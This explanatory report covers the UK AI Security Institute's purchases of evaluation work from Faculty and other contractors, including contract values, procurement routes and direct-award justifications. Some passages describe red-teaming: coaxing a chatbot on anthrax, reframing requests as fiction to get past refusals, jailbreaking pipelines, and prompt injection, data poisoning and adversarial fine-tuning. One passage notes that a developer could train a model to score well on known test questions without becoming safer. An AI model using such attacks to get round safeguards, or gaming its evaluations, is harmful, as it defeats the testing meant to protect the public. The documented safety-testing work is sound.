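# Faculty AI and other private contractors in the UK AI Safety Institute's evaluation work

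## Why the institute buys testing from private firms

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the British government. It tests advanced general-purpose AI models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to find out whether they could help someone do serious harm and how well their built-in protections hold. Its own staff do much of the testing, and it buys more from consultancies, research organisations and small specialist firms. Faculty, a London AI consultancy, has drawn the most attention of these suppliers. It traded as ASI Data Science until 2019 and has also worked for defence clients, other government departments and AI developers. Accenture, the international consulting group, has owned it since 2026.

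### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. ("Frontier" means the most capable models of the day.) Donelan (2023), then Technology Secretary, described the change as a move to a more permanent structure in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee. The institute launched on 2 November 2023. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's press release that day, listed the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among the first partners.

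*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), divided the Taskforce's work. The research team and its testing moved to the new institute, while the search for uses of AI in public services stayed with the department's policy staff. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has always been part of DSIT, so a firm that works for the institute has the department as its customer. Its two directors are now Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who both signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

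When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the Taskforce, the department employed one AI researcher (AI Security Institute, 2024). About a year later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) said the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models.

The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. DSIT has set aside £240 million for it in the 2026–27 to 2029–30 research settlement, an average of £60 million a year. In October 2026 the Chancellor promised a further £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The extra money would raise the average to £90 million a year if it were spread over the same four years.

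No law obliges developers to give the institute access to their models. In 2023 the leading companies pledged the Taskforce priority access, and DSIT has since reported agreements with the major developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the arrangement as a matter of goodwill, and events in the autumn of 2026 support that description. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already held back its Mythos 5.1 model. The Trump administration then dropped the request, according to a newspaper report carried by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days. Contractors that test unreleased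 models for the institute also depend on developers to provide them.

### What a test consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In a simple one, testers might give a model fifty computer-security puzzles of increasing difficulty inside a sealed network and count how many it solves. DSIT said in 2023 that the result is neither a pass nor a fail. The institute does not certify models as safe, is not a regulator, and is not responsible for a developer's decision to release a model.

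Red-teaming means attacking a model to make it fail or misbehave. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, opens with four experts in an office on Parliament Square trying to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. They ask for a list of ingredients in various ways, and when the chatbot refuses, they turn to a custom algorithm.

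Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with requests like these. They include training the model to refuse and filters that screen questions and answers. A tester might send the same 200 harmful requests twice, once in plain words and once written as scenes from a novel, and compare how many the model answers each time. Testers call a trick that gets round a refusal a "jailbreak".

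These terms overlap. The anthrax session used red-teaming to test a safeguard. An evaluation of ability measures something different, because a model may be capable of a task that its safeguards prevent it from doing for a stranger. A developer could fix a weak filter without changing the model's underlying ability.

For example, testing might begin because officials worry that a model could guide an unskilled criminal through breaking into a company's computer network.

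The institute decides whether to prioritise that risk over others. In 2023 DSIT named four areas for early attention. The first, which covers the break-in, is abilities that can be used for good or harm, such as knowledge of hacking or biology. The others are harms to society, such as bias and manipulation; the security of AI systems themselves; and loss of human control over them.

Someone must then turn the worry into tasks by building a dummy network, planting weaknesses in it, writing the model's instructions and deciding what will count as success. The role of outside firms is clearest in the official record at this design stage. In a notice for a contract that began in October 2024, DSIT (2025) said the institute needed "external evaluations", meaning programs that assess the dangerous capabilities of frontier models, to add to its own collection.

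The testers then run the test by connecting the model to the tasks and repeating each one many times, because a model's answers vary between attempts. The institute has written free software for this, called Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, as do independent evaluators. A firm that writes its test in Inspect can hand it over for the institute's staff to run. Suppliers can also take on more of the work. For one contract, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), DSIT wanted a partner to help the institute deliver both research and evaluations.

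Some tests are much harder to grade than others. In the break-in test, a computer can check whether the model fetched a file from the dummy network. The anthrax test needs someone who knows enough microbiology to judge whether an answer would bring an attacker any closer to a weapon, and two such people may disagree. In 2023, DSIT expected tests of this kind to draw heavily on expertise inside and outside government. It did not list grading as a separate task in either of the two contract notices, so it is less clear how the institute and its contractors divide the grading than how they divide the test design. This matters because whoever sets the standard for a "helpful" answer largely determines how dangerous the model appears.

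Official accounts of the last stage, reporting, focus on the institute itself. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute recommends ways for developers to reduce risks and that its testing had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The public gets a more general picture. The institute's main publication of this kind is the Frontier AI Trends Report, which Computer Weekly described as the product of two years of research and experiment in cyber security and other scientific fields.

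### The government's reasons for going outside

The clearest reason in the official documents is volume. In 2024, DSIT wanted outside evaluations to "massively increase" the number in the institute's suite. A small team would fall behind because the four areas are broad, new models keep arriving, and a test stops being useful once every good model can complete it.

Speed is a related reason, though officials have put it more generally. The institute describes itself as a startup within government that combines the authority of the state with the agility of the private sector. DSIT recorded a closing date of 9 October for the 2024 contract and awarded it twelve days later, on 21 October, with work to start the same day. By comparison, recruiting and vetting a civil servant usually takes months.

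The institute also buys testing because skilled people are scarce. In June 2023 the department had a single AI researcher, who could hardly have tested anything alone, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute still pays less than private employers. DSIT observed in 2023 that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems and that most such work took place inside the companies that built them. This shortage is awkward for a buyer, because many of the few people with experience will have gained it by working for AI developers or will hope to sell to them later.

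DSIT also had a market reason to use private firms. In 2023 it promised to support the young British "assurance" industry, meaning firms that check AI systems for others, and to complement these firms instead of competing with them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like the institute to go further and help steer government purchases towards domestic firms, with a national accreditation body to certify those that meet its requirements. On this view, a testing contract produces a test and also helps to sustain a company that can produce more.

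There is less evidence for two other explanations, security clearance and short-term need. DSIT gave neither as a purpose in its two notices. On clearance, it argued almost the opposite in 2023, saying that only governments could run evaluations on national security matters, because these require access to very sensitive knowledge, and that the institute would turn to the defence and national security community for help. Cleared staff may well make a firm eligible for work that its rivals cannot take on. That would explain why one firm wins a contract over another, but not why the institute buys testing from private firms at all.

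Short-term need is a more plausible reason. The 2024 contract ran for just over five months and ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the government's financial year. That timing could reflect a temporary shortage of staff, or a budget that officials had to spend before the year closed. If a staff shortage were the only reason, we would expect the institute to buy less testing as it grew, yet the contract that DSIT signed in July 2025 was worth £5 million, compared with £2.3 million for the earlier one. Two contracts are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that outside help was only a stopgap.

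Buying testing from private firms is in tension with part of the original case for the institute. DSIT argued in 2023 that government had a key role in providing evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". A firm that depends on selling to many clients is subject to those pressures, so the choice of supplier matters more for evaluations than for routine purchases.

### Ways to buy the work

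DSIT signs the institute's contracts through a commercial office that it shares with the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Money can reach an outside organisation through four main routes.

A direct award gives a contract to a supplier without a competition. Procurement law allows this for larger contracts only in limited circumstances, such as when the need is extremely urgent or no other supplier is capable. It is the quickest route, but the department has no rival bids to judge the price or quality against.

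A dynamic purchasing system is a list of approved suppliers that firms can join at any time if they meet the entry conditions. Government departments invite suppliers on the list to compete for contracts. The government keeps one for AI, under the reference RM6200, and DSIT used it to award the £5 million contract of July 2025 to the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Eighteen suppliers bid, thirteen of them small or medium-sized enterprises. DSIT's scoring favoured expertise over a low price, with quality worth 70 per cent of the marks, price 20 per cent and "social value", the wider public benefit that a bidder offers, 10 per cent.

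A framework works in a similar way, except that the list is normally closed. Suppliers compete once for a place and agree general terms, often including maximum prices. Departments then "call off" particular jobs under those terms. Depending on the framework's rules, a department may hold a smaller competition among the listed firms or go straight to one of them.

The official labels for these routes can mislead, so the number of bids is a better guide to whether a contract was open to competition. On Contracts Finder, the government's website for contract notices, a "call-off" from a dynamic purchasing system can mean either a mini-competition or a direct purchase. DSIT filed the July 2025 notice under the heading for contracts awarded without prior publication of a call for competition, which suggests a direct award, but the notice records eighteen tenders.

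The fourth route is a grant, which normally supports a project that the researchers have proposed themselves, whereas under a contract the department specifies a service and pays for it. The institute says it has more than £15 million available in grants. In Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, Hogarth described one scheme, the Challenge Fund, as support for researchers working on problems such as resistance to misuse and human oversight of autonomous systems.

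Contracts and grants are not always clearly distinct. Under the 2024 contract, DSIT paid a small London company, Smarter Society, to administer a fund for outside evaluations, so the company named on a contract may not have written the tests.

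## Faculty's contracts with the institute

DSIT placed at least four orders with Faculty for the institute or its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. Work on three of them began in September 2023, January 2024 and November 2024, and DSIT dated the fourth 20 December 2024. It placed the first two orders without a competition and the last two through RM6200, the government's dynamic purchasing system for AI. DSIT has published prices totalling £1,840,430 for all but the December 2024 order.

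### A contract timed for the Bletchley Park summit

On 5 September 2023 DSIT agreed to pay Faculty £487,325, before VAT, for research running until 3 November. The Contracts Finder entry (2023) lists 5 September as the closing date for bids, the award date and the first day of work. DSIT recorded the procedure as "DIRECT AWARD" and linked to an introduction to the AI Safety Summit, the international meeting that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

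In *AI Safety Research Services*, a notice on the government's Find Tender website for larger contracts, DSIT referred to "a unique capability Faculty have" but did not name the capability or list any tasks.

On 20 October, about three-quarters of the way through the contract, the trade news site IT Security Guru (2023) covered it together with the Taskforce's agreements with two other firms, Advai and Gryphon Scientific. It listed two subjects for the three firms' work: how AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields, and the risks around current safeguards. Evaluators often call the first "uplift" and measure it by comparing what people can do with and without a model's help. The findings were to feed into discussions at the summit between governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. The article did not divide the subjects among the firms, so Faculty may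 have worked on either or both.

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its second progress report two days before the summit. The report promised ten-minute demonstrations on the opening day, covering misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The Taskforce counted Faculty among its 11 partner organisations and said it had developed the research programme with them. Faculty's work would fit most naturally under misuse, but the Taskforce did not link any demonstration to a particular firm.

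### The legal test for a direct award

The Public Contracts Regulations 2015 governed purchases like this one until February 2025. Central government departments generally had to advertise services contracts worth more than about £139,000, including VAT, and let suppliers compete for them. DSIT relied on an exception in regulation 32(2)(b)(ii), which allowed a buyer to negotiate with a single supplier when "competition is absent for technical reasons".

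To use that exception, a buyer had to satisfy three conditions:

- Only one supplier could provide the service, for a technical reason.
- No reasonable alternative or substitute existed.
- The buyer had not caused the lack of competition by drawing up its requirements too narrowly.

A department could not, for example, require testing software that only one firm owned if other software would do the job as well. The European directive behind the regulations gave examples of technical reasons, such as know-how or tools that only one supplier has. Courts have read such exceptions narrowly and expected the buyer to prove that they apply. Being the best firm available, or the quickest to start, is not enough.

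In its notice, DSIT asserted that the first condition was met without giving evidence. It wrote that the services "can only be supplied by Faculty owing to technical reasons", which restates the condition. It did not identify the capability, name any other firm it had considered or explain why a substitute would not do. The single tender recorded in the notice is weak evidence that only Faculty could do the work, because a department that approaches one firm will normally get one tender. The regulations required buyers to keep a written record of the circumstances that justified a direct award, so DSIT may hold a better explanation.

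DSIT's claim has some merit. There were so few experienced testers outside the AI developers in 2023 that a firm with working tools and a team ready to start might have had no equal in Britain. However, the Taskforce was signing up other technical organisations in the same few weeks, some of them for work on closely related subjects. That does not refute the claim, since two firms can each be the only one able to do a different job. But without knowing what Faculty's job was, nobody outside the department can tell whether another firm could have done it.

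The summit is a more obvious reason for the hurry than any technical one. The regulations had a separate exception for extreme urgency, but it covered only events that the buyer could not have foreseen and had not caused. DSIT did not cite that exception, and would have struggled to use it because the government had called the summit itself.

In the notice, DSIT selected the option declaring that the purchase "falls outside the scope of application of the regulations", then gave regulation 32 as the explanation. This makes little sense, because regulation 32 is an exception, and a buyer needs an exception only if the regulations apply to the purchase.

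The regulations exempted research and development services unless the buyer paid the whole cost and kept the benefits for use in its own affairs. DSIT could perhaps have claimed this exemption by arguing that research for an international summit was meant to benefit others as well, but it did not make that argument in the notice.

Officials were more likely in the habit of choosing the wrong option. DSIT made the same selection, with almost the same explanation, for direct awards to Pattern Labs in Find Tender's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) and to Gryphon Scientific in Find Tender's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024). It even chose the same option for the July 2025 contract that drew eighteen bids. The form had a suitable option, for services that only one supplier can provide, and officials chose it for a direct award to the French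 organisation SaferAI in Find Tender's *Justification* (2025). The odd statement is therefore weak evidence that Faculty or anyone else tried to avoid the rules.

### A larger direct award in January 2024

Two months after the summit, DSIT gave Faculty a contract worth £1,054,475, more than twice the value of the summit contract, for work from 11 January to 11 April 2024. It again awarded the contract without a competition. In the Contracts Finder (2024) entry, DSIT gave more detail than it had for the summit contract, naming four subjects: "Multi modal models, Jailbreaking pipeline, Bio data obfuscation and Spear-phishing".

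Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text, so their safeguards have more kinds of material to check. A jailbreaking pipeline is presumably software that automates many attempts to get round a model's refusals and records the results. Spear-phishing is fraud that uses a message written for a particular victim, and an evaluation might measure how much a model helps a fraudster write one.

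"Bio data obfuscation", which means disguising biological data, is harder to interpret. Faculty may have been looking for ways to keep dangerous biological information away from models or testing whether models recognise it when it is disguised, and DSIT's description would fit either.

In Find a Tender (2024), DSIT justified the award in exactly the same words as before. The argument is harder to accept for this contract. The four subjects call for different skills, and having unique tools for testing refusals would not make a firm the only one able to study fraudulent emails. DSIT needed a technical reason that covered each subject, or a reason why one firm had to do all four. Combining separate jobs until only one supplier can do them all would come close to the artificial narrowing that the regulations ruled out.

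Faculty may have built something under the summit contract that all the later work depended on. That would be a better argument, though an uncomfortable one, because one direct award would have helped to justify the next. DSIT did not make this argument in either notice.

The two notices also give different dates for the award. The Contracts Finder notice gives 1 January, a public holiday. The Find a Tender notice gives 16 January as the date DSIT concluded the contract, but officials probably entered the publication date by mistake. DSIT published the notice that day, and the two dates also match in its notices for Pattern Labs and Gryphon Scientific. If 16 January were correct, Faculty would have begun without a signed contract, because the work was due to start five days earlier.

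### The safeguards survey of November 2024

DSIT took longer over its next purchase from Faculty and used a more open route. Bids closed at noon on 16 September 2024, DSIT awarded the £298,630 contract on 16 October, and work ran from 11 November to 31 March 2025. A second entry on Contracts Finder (2024) records the purchase as a call-off from a dynamic purchasing system, which the order form identifies as RM6200.

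Under the 2015 regulations, a department that used such a system had to invite every supplier admitted to the relevant category to bid. So there should have been a competition, and the order form does incorporate a tender from Faculty. DSIT did not publish the number of bids, so it is unclear how much competition Faculty faced.

The work concerned threat models, which are organised accounts of who might attack a system, what they would want from it, how they might get in and what stands in their way. Threat modelling comes from computer security, and the blog post *AI Risk Assessment via Threat Modelling* (2026) explains how people have extended it to AI. The institute wanted threat models of "abuse", by which it meant the use of a language model's abilities to help with crime or other undesirable behaviour. The attacker here may be an ordinary user who wants the model to do something its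 developer has forbidden.

Faculty's part was to supply information for these models. It had to map three features of selected "closed-source" AI systems, whose developers keep the inner workings private:

- The attack surface is every point at which an outsider can reach the system. In an office building, it would be the doors, windows and loading bay.
- An attack vector is a route that an intruder could take through one of those points, such as an unlocked window.
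- The safeguards, in the same building, would be the locks, alarms and guards.

A map of this kind helps testers decide where to look. If a system can receive material in four ways and its developer has described protections for only three, the institute's staff would have good reason to test the fourth first. They could also use the map to compare systems from different developers, which is difficult when each company has its own vocabulary for its defences. An earlier version of the notice, which Contracts Finder (2024) marks as replaced, mentions this second use. In it, DSIT asked for help with the institute's "taxonomies of safeguards and attacks".

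In the order form, DSIT (2024) called the job "AISI Safeguard Survey Partner". "Survey" seems to mean a systematic catalogue rather than a questionnaire. Its subject was defences and the ways round them, not how often people misuse AI. DSIT left the exact deliverables and the timetable for progress reports to a separate specification, which it did not publish with the form. In the public description, DSIT also did not name the AI systems or specify whether Faculty would attack them itself or work from documents and earlier research.

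In describing what the institute was looking for, DSIT wrote that the chosen partner would be a "significant strategic collaborator" of the institute's Safeguards team and would contribute "key information" to its models of system security. This description would have applied to whichever firm won, so it is not an endorsement of Faculty. DSIT used the government's standard terms for RM6200 and added no special ones.

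Still, we can infer something about the job's importance from the wording. A contractor that helps describe the threats can influence which tests the institute considers, whereas one that runs a finished test has limited room to affect the result. If the contractor overlooks a threat, the institute might not test for it. The institute's own staff could correct such omissions, since Faculty was contributing to their threat models and not writing the final versions.

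Faculty had two "key subcontractors", Blacksmiths Group Ltd and Tulpa Limited, according to the order form, which does not describe their roles. Under the government's standard terms, a subcontractor generally counts as key if it delivers a whole package of work, plays a critical part, or receives more than a tenth of the contract's value. A tenth of this contract was just under £30,000. Either company could therefore have received a fairly small share of the money or done much of the mapping.

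The contract's potential value is also uncertain. DSIT listed it on Contracts Finder as £298,000 to £900,000 but awarded £298,630. DSIT may have wanted room for further work, but the order form sets an initial period of five months and does not mention an extension.

### The order of December 2024

DSIT (2024) dated another order form with Faculty on 20 December 2024, when the safeguards survey was less than six weeks old. The order was for three months, and DSIT could extend it by another three. DSIT removed the price, start date and project name before releasing the form, so the project's general subject is unknown. The form still contains the most revealing terms of any of Faculty's contracts with the institute.

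One clause required Faculty to pay for its computing power up to a limit and DSIT to reimburse anything above that. The order for the safeguards survey had no such clause, and Faculty could not claim any expenses under it. DSIT also attached schedules on security, computer services and service levels that it had not used for the survey. These differences suggest that Faculty was to run models or build software on a considerable scale. Faculty had to report progress every week, and DSIT paid it monthly from a rate card, a list of charges for different grades of staff or kinds of work.

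A special term gives the institute ownership of any intellectual property Faculty developed under the order, and gives Faculty a permanent licence to reuse it. Faculty must tell the institute before doing so, and the institute may refuse if it has a reasonable justification. This is more generous to Faculty than the standard terms, which ordinarily let a supplier use such material only to carry out the contract.

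The clause could matter a good deal if the work produced tests. Faculty might, for example, write a set of questions for the institute and later want to use them for an AI developer that was also its client. Reuse would spread a good test more widely and save the cost of writing another. It could also show the developer what the institute looks for, and a company that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them without making it any safer. The institute's protection is its right to refuse. How well that works depends on how much detail Faculty gives in its notice and how closely officials look at each request.

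It is less clear how DSIT chose Faculty for this order. The form carries the RM6200 reference, which suggests a competition, but the contract does not include Faculty's tender, whereas the contract for the safeguards survey did. The form lists no subcontractors.

### What the work cost

The three published prices give very different weekly rates. The figures below count both the first and last day of each contract.

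| Start of work | Route | Length | Price | Cost per week |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| September 2023 | Direct award | 8.6 weeks | £487,325 | about £56,900 |
| January 2024 | Direct award | 13.1 weeks | £1,054,475 | about £80,200 |
| November 2024 | RM6200 | 20.1 weeks | £298,630 | about £14,800 |

The January 2024 contract accounts for 57 per cent of the £1,840,430 total. Leaving it out gives £785,955. The full total is still a minimum because it excludes the December 2024 order.

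Assuming a consultant costs £1,200 a day, the summit contract would pay for nine or ten full-time consultants, the January 2024 contract for about thirteen, and the safeguards survey for two or three. The real teams may have been quite different, since the prices could also cover computing, subcontractors or outside specialists.

The table does not show that competition caused the price to fall by three-quarters or more. The contracts were for different jobs, and a catalogue of safeguards probably needs fewer people than four research projects at once. Judging value for money would require knowing the daily rates and what Faculty delivered. The sums are modest for the institute, as Faculty's known contracts, spread over about nineteen months, total less than 3 per cent of the £66 million the institute now receives a year.

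### Later contracts and published results

Ministers have given a contract start date that matches none of these orders. In March 2025 an MP asked for a copy of the full November 2024 contract and for its value. Feryal Clark (2025), then a junior minister at DSIT, replied in *Faculty: Contracts* about a contract that had begun in February 2024. She added that this was five months before the general election, held in July, so the month was not a simple slip. She gave the same date in a second written answer (2025) a few days later.

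She may have meant the January 2024 contract and got the month slightly wrong. But that contract was due to end in April 2024, and almost a year later Clark said officials were still engaging routinely with Faculty.

She said they did so "as part of the contract management process", which would fit the two orders then running or recently finished. She may instead have meant a fifth contract, for the institute or another part of the department.

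No known contract between Faculty and the institute dates from later in 2025 or from 2026. In that period, Faculty won a Home Office contract for AI infrastructure (Contracts Finder, 2025) and a government contract for AI trials connected with the "EU Reset", the government's effort to improve relations with the European Union (another Contracts Finder entry, 2025). Neither entry describes work for the institute. If DSIT used its option to extend the December 2024 order, Faculty could have been working for the institute until about mid-2025.

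Published results are just as scarce. The Taskforce named Faculty as a partner in 2023 but did not credit it with any findings. In a job advertisement, *Senior Research Scientist*, Faculty says its safety team has tested models for "national safety institutes" as well as for leading developers. The published examples it gives are documents from two developers, OpenAI and Meta. Faculty's work may well have gone into the institute's reports without credit, or into advice that the institute keeps private because it describes weaknesses in AI systems in use.

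## Other firms the institute hired

Between December 2023 and January 2026, DSIT bought evaluation work for the institute from at least 16 suppliers besides Faculty, under 22 contracts worth £20.9 million in total. Faculty got its early work without a competition, which was usual at the time. DSIT hired nine other suppliers the same way in the first months of 2024. Faculty's January 2024 contract was unusually large, worth 2.7 times as much as the largest contract among those nine suppliers, and no other commercial firm on the list has received as much for designing or running tests.

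### The known contracts

The table gives the latest value DSIT published for each contract, including any increase after the award. Each date is the start of work or, where DSIT did not publish a start date, the date of the award. "Purchasing system" is short for dynamic purchasing system. The number of bids appears where DSIT published it.

| Date | Supplier | Kind | Value | Route | Task |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
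| Dec 2023 | Advai | Company | £30,000 | Framework | Research evaluation and computing |
| Jan 2024 | Trail of Bits | Company | £255,600 | Direct award | Evaluation of safeguards |
| Jan 2024 | Gryphon Scientific | Company | £392,487 | Direct award | Analysis and research |
| Jan 2024 | Prolific | Company | £220,000 | Direct award | Recruiting people for studies |
| Jan 2024 | Ginkgo Bioworks | Company | £289,800 | Direct award | Automated biology tests |
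| Feb 2024 | Pattern Labs | Company | £293,151 | Direct award | Cyber evaluation and safeguards |
| Feb 2024 | FutureHouse | Non-profit | £235,084 | Direct award | Biology tests using software tools |
| Feb 2024 | Rethink Priorities | Non-profit | £155,012 | Direct award | Sets of tasks for testing models |
| Mar 2024 | Turing Innovations | Academic | £160,750 | Direct award | Red-teaming with human experts |
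| Mar 2024 | Signature Science | Company | £148,897 | Direct award | Automated chemistry tests |
| Jul 2024 | Deloitte | Company | £400,000 | Purchasing system, 4 bids | Automated chemistry and biology tests |
| Aug 2024 | Imperial College Projects | Academic | £210,281 | Purchasing system, 2 bids | Laboratory trial of AI help |
| Sep 2024 | Pattern Labs | Company | £459,875 | Not stated | Attacks on models and defences |
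| Oct 2024 | Smarter Society | Intermediary | £2,300,000 | Purchasing system | Running a fund for evaluations |
| Dec 2024 | Capgemini | Intermediary | £1,875,000 | Purchasing system | Help with hiring test developers |
| Jan 2025 | RAND Europe | Non-profit | £692,955 | Purchasing system | Studies of AI help with cyber attacks |
| Jan 2025 | Prolific | Company | £1,400,000 | Two-stage competition | Recruiting people for studies |
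| Feb 2025 | Deloitte | Company | £950,000 | Open competition, 3 bids | Chemistry and biology tests, with grading |
| Jul 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | Non-profit | £5,000,000 | Purchasing system, 18 bids | Cyber and autonomy research and tests |
| Aug 2025 | Prolific | Company | £5,000,000 | Purchasing system, 2 bids | Recruiting people for studies |
| Oct 2025 | SaferAI | Non-profit | £63,543 | Direct award | Review of the institute's methods |
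| Jan 2026 | RAND Europe | Non-profit | £348,959 | Purchasing system | Monitoring AI risks to infrastructure |

Commercial firms account for £9.8 million of the total, but two-thirds of that is for Prolific, which recruits participants for online studies and does not design the tests. Non-profits and academic bodies account for £6.9 million, three-quarters of it for Rethink Priorities. The academic bodies are the companies through which Imperial College London and the Alan Turing Institute take on outside work. The other £4.2 million went to two intermediaries, which DSIT hired to help it obtain evaluations from others.

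Excluding Prolific and the intermediaries, the commercial firms in the table received £3.2 million. Faculty's published contracts add £1.8 million to that, so Faculty has received more than a third of the known spending on commercial firms that design or run tests. Deloitte is next with £1.35 million.

### Direct awards and competitions

The nine direct awards of early 2024 totalled £2.15 million, an average of about £239,000. Seven of the nine suppliers were American, and the other two, Prolific and Turing Innovations, were British. This made Faculty one of three British suppliers to get work by direct award.

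In Find a Tender, DSIT made the same single-supplier claim for almost all these awards as for Faculty's, changing only the supplier's name. The claim appears for Trail of Bits in DSIT's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024) and for Turing Innovations in its *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*.

Later competitions cast doubt on some of these claims. In January 2024, BEIS's *Automated Benchmarking and Red Line Knowledge Identification (Bio)* (2024) stated that only Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, could supply the automated biology tests that the institute needed. (The government had abolished BEIS, the old business department, in 2023, but officials still filed some notices under its name.) DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) records that five months later, four suppliers bid to write automated tests covering both biology and chemistry, and Deloitte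 won.

Rethink Priorities was the only possible supplier of a set of test tasks in February 2024, according to DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’) to use in the evaluation of AI* (2024). By contrast, eighteen organisations bid when DSIT sought a partner for cyber and autonomy research the following year.

It seems more likely that officials approached an organisation they already knew and did not have time to look for others than that only one supplier was capable. Five months is a short time for the number of capable suppliers to rise from one to four, even in a growing market. The later jobs were not identical to the earlier ones, however, and Ginkgo also had to identify "red line knowledge", which presumably means facts too dangerous for any model to give out. Officials may have chosen Faculty in the same way, although no known competition has covered the four subjects of its January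 2024 contract.

Direct awards make up 11 per cent of the table's total value but 84 per cent of Faculty's published total. Timing, rather than favouritism, appears to explain the difference. Faculty did most of its known work before mid-April 2024, a period when DSIT was hiring nearly everyone directly. The only known direct award in the table after that spring is the small one to SaferAI.

Competitions could be slow, which helps explain why DSIT avoided them at first. Bids for the cyber studies contract that RAND Europe won closed on 23 August 2024, and DSIT awarded it on 23 January 2025 (DSIT, 2025).

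Several contracts also grew after DSIT signed them. DSIT raised the value of Pattern Labs' first contract by half, from £195,434 to £293,151, and moved its end date to 25 April (DSIT, 2024). DSIT's *Automated benchmarking and red line knowledge identification (Chem)* (2024) explains that a change to Signature Science's contract pushed it over the value at which DSIT had to publish a notice on Find a Tender. A change to Turing Innovations' contract also pushed it over that threshold.

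The best explanation of such an increase concerns Prolific, to which DSIT (2025) had given a one-year contract worth £1 million. By May 2025, four months in, DSIT needed another £400,000 to keep the studies going, and it argued in its *prj_4673* (2025) that it could not move them to a different supplier halfway through. That is reasonable, because changing the pool of participants partway could spoil the results, but it also means that the original contractor gets the extra work without competing for it.

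### Writing and grading chemistry and biology tests

Much of the institute's early spending went on automated tests, in which a computer puts a set of questions to a model and marks the answers. Ginkgo worked on biology, and Signature Science, a Texan company, worked on chemistry.

DSIT paid FutureHouse, a San Francisco non-profit that builds AI systems for biologists, for what it called "tool-enabled bio evals" (DSIT, 2024). These tests let a model use software, such as a database of genes, instead of relying on what it learned in training. A model that answers badly from memory may do much better with a scientist's usual tools, in which case a test without them would understate the danger. The work was to take eight weeks, from 5 February to 1 April, according to a second notice (DSIT, 2024).

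A year later DSIT was asking for much more than questions. In DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), the notice for Deloitte's £950,000 contract, it listed four tasks:

- writing questions or practical tasks;
- writing the marking guides;
- finding experts to attempt the tasks, so that the institute would have human scores for comparison;
- finding experts to grade answers.

Suppose a task is to explain why a harmless reaction failed, and the marking guide gives ten points for a full answer. A model's score of eight means little by itself, but if professional chemists average six, the institute knows that the model is better than they are at this kind of problem.

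Deloitte's contract also indicates that outside experts do some of the grading, at least in chemistry and biology, using marking guides that a contractor has written. The institute kept some influence by promising Deloitte detailed guidance on every item. DSIT expected Deloitte to subcontract about 9 per cent of the work (about £85,500) for "wet lab" studies, which are physical experiments with chemicals or organisms.

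### Pattern Labs and attacks on safeguards

Trail of Bits, a New York computer-security firm, evaluated "guardrails", or safeguards, but DSIT published little about the job beyond its title and price. The second contract with Pattern Labs, an American security company, is much better documented.

According to the text of that contract, which the government technology news site PublicTechnology examined, Pattern Labs was to develop realistic attacks that outsiders might use to get harmful help from an AI system, develop defences against them, and run experiments on both. The systems included the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 2. DSIT excluded attacks meant to interrupt a service or steal users' data.

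The contract mentioned four kinds of attack, which differ in where the attacker gets in:

- In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions intended to override the developer's own.
- In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page.
- Training data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the material from which a model learns.
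- Adversarial fine-tuning means giving a finished model extra training that wears away its refusals.

Asking a model awkward questions would reveal only some of these weaknesses. To study poisoned data, for instance, a tester must train a model on it and compare that model with one trained on clean data.

DSIT also wanted collections of requests that a model should refuse, such as those for hate speech or malicious code. The institute could give each new model the same requests and count the refusals, with and without one of Pattern Labs' attacks.

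Under the initial terms, Pattern Labs was to spend the first month agreeing a plan with the institute's safeguards researchers, then deliver code, data and advice continuously and meet one of the researchers every week. The institute has not credited particular findings to the company.

The contract ran for six months from 17 September 2024, with an option for three more. DSIT's *AI Specific Attacks and Safeguards* (2024) lists a deadline of 6 June 2024, more than three months before work began. That gap suggests DSIT held a competition, since officials usually recorded much shorter gaps for direct awards, but DSIT did not say how it awarded the contract.

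Faculty's safeguards survey ran during the same winter, for the same part of the institute. It catalogued ways to attack AI systems, while Pattern Labs built attacks and tried them out. When DSIT used a more open route, it paid Faculty roughly what it paid Pattern Labs, a specialist competitor. Faculty's contract on Contracts Finder works out at about £14,800 a week, and Pattern Labs' at about £17,800 a week over six months or £11,800 over nine.

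### Measuring what AI adds to human ability

The institute pays for studies of uplift, the help that people get from AI, because testing a model alone cannot show whether it would help a real person do something dangerous.

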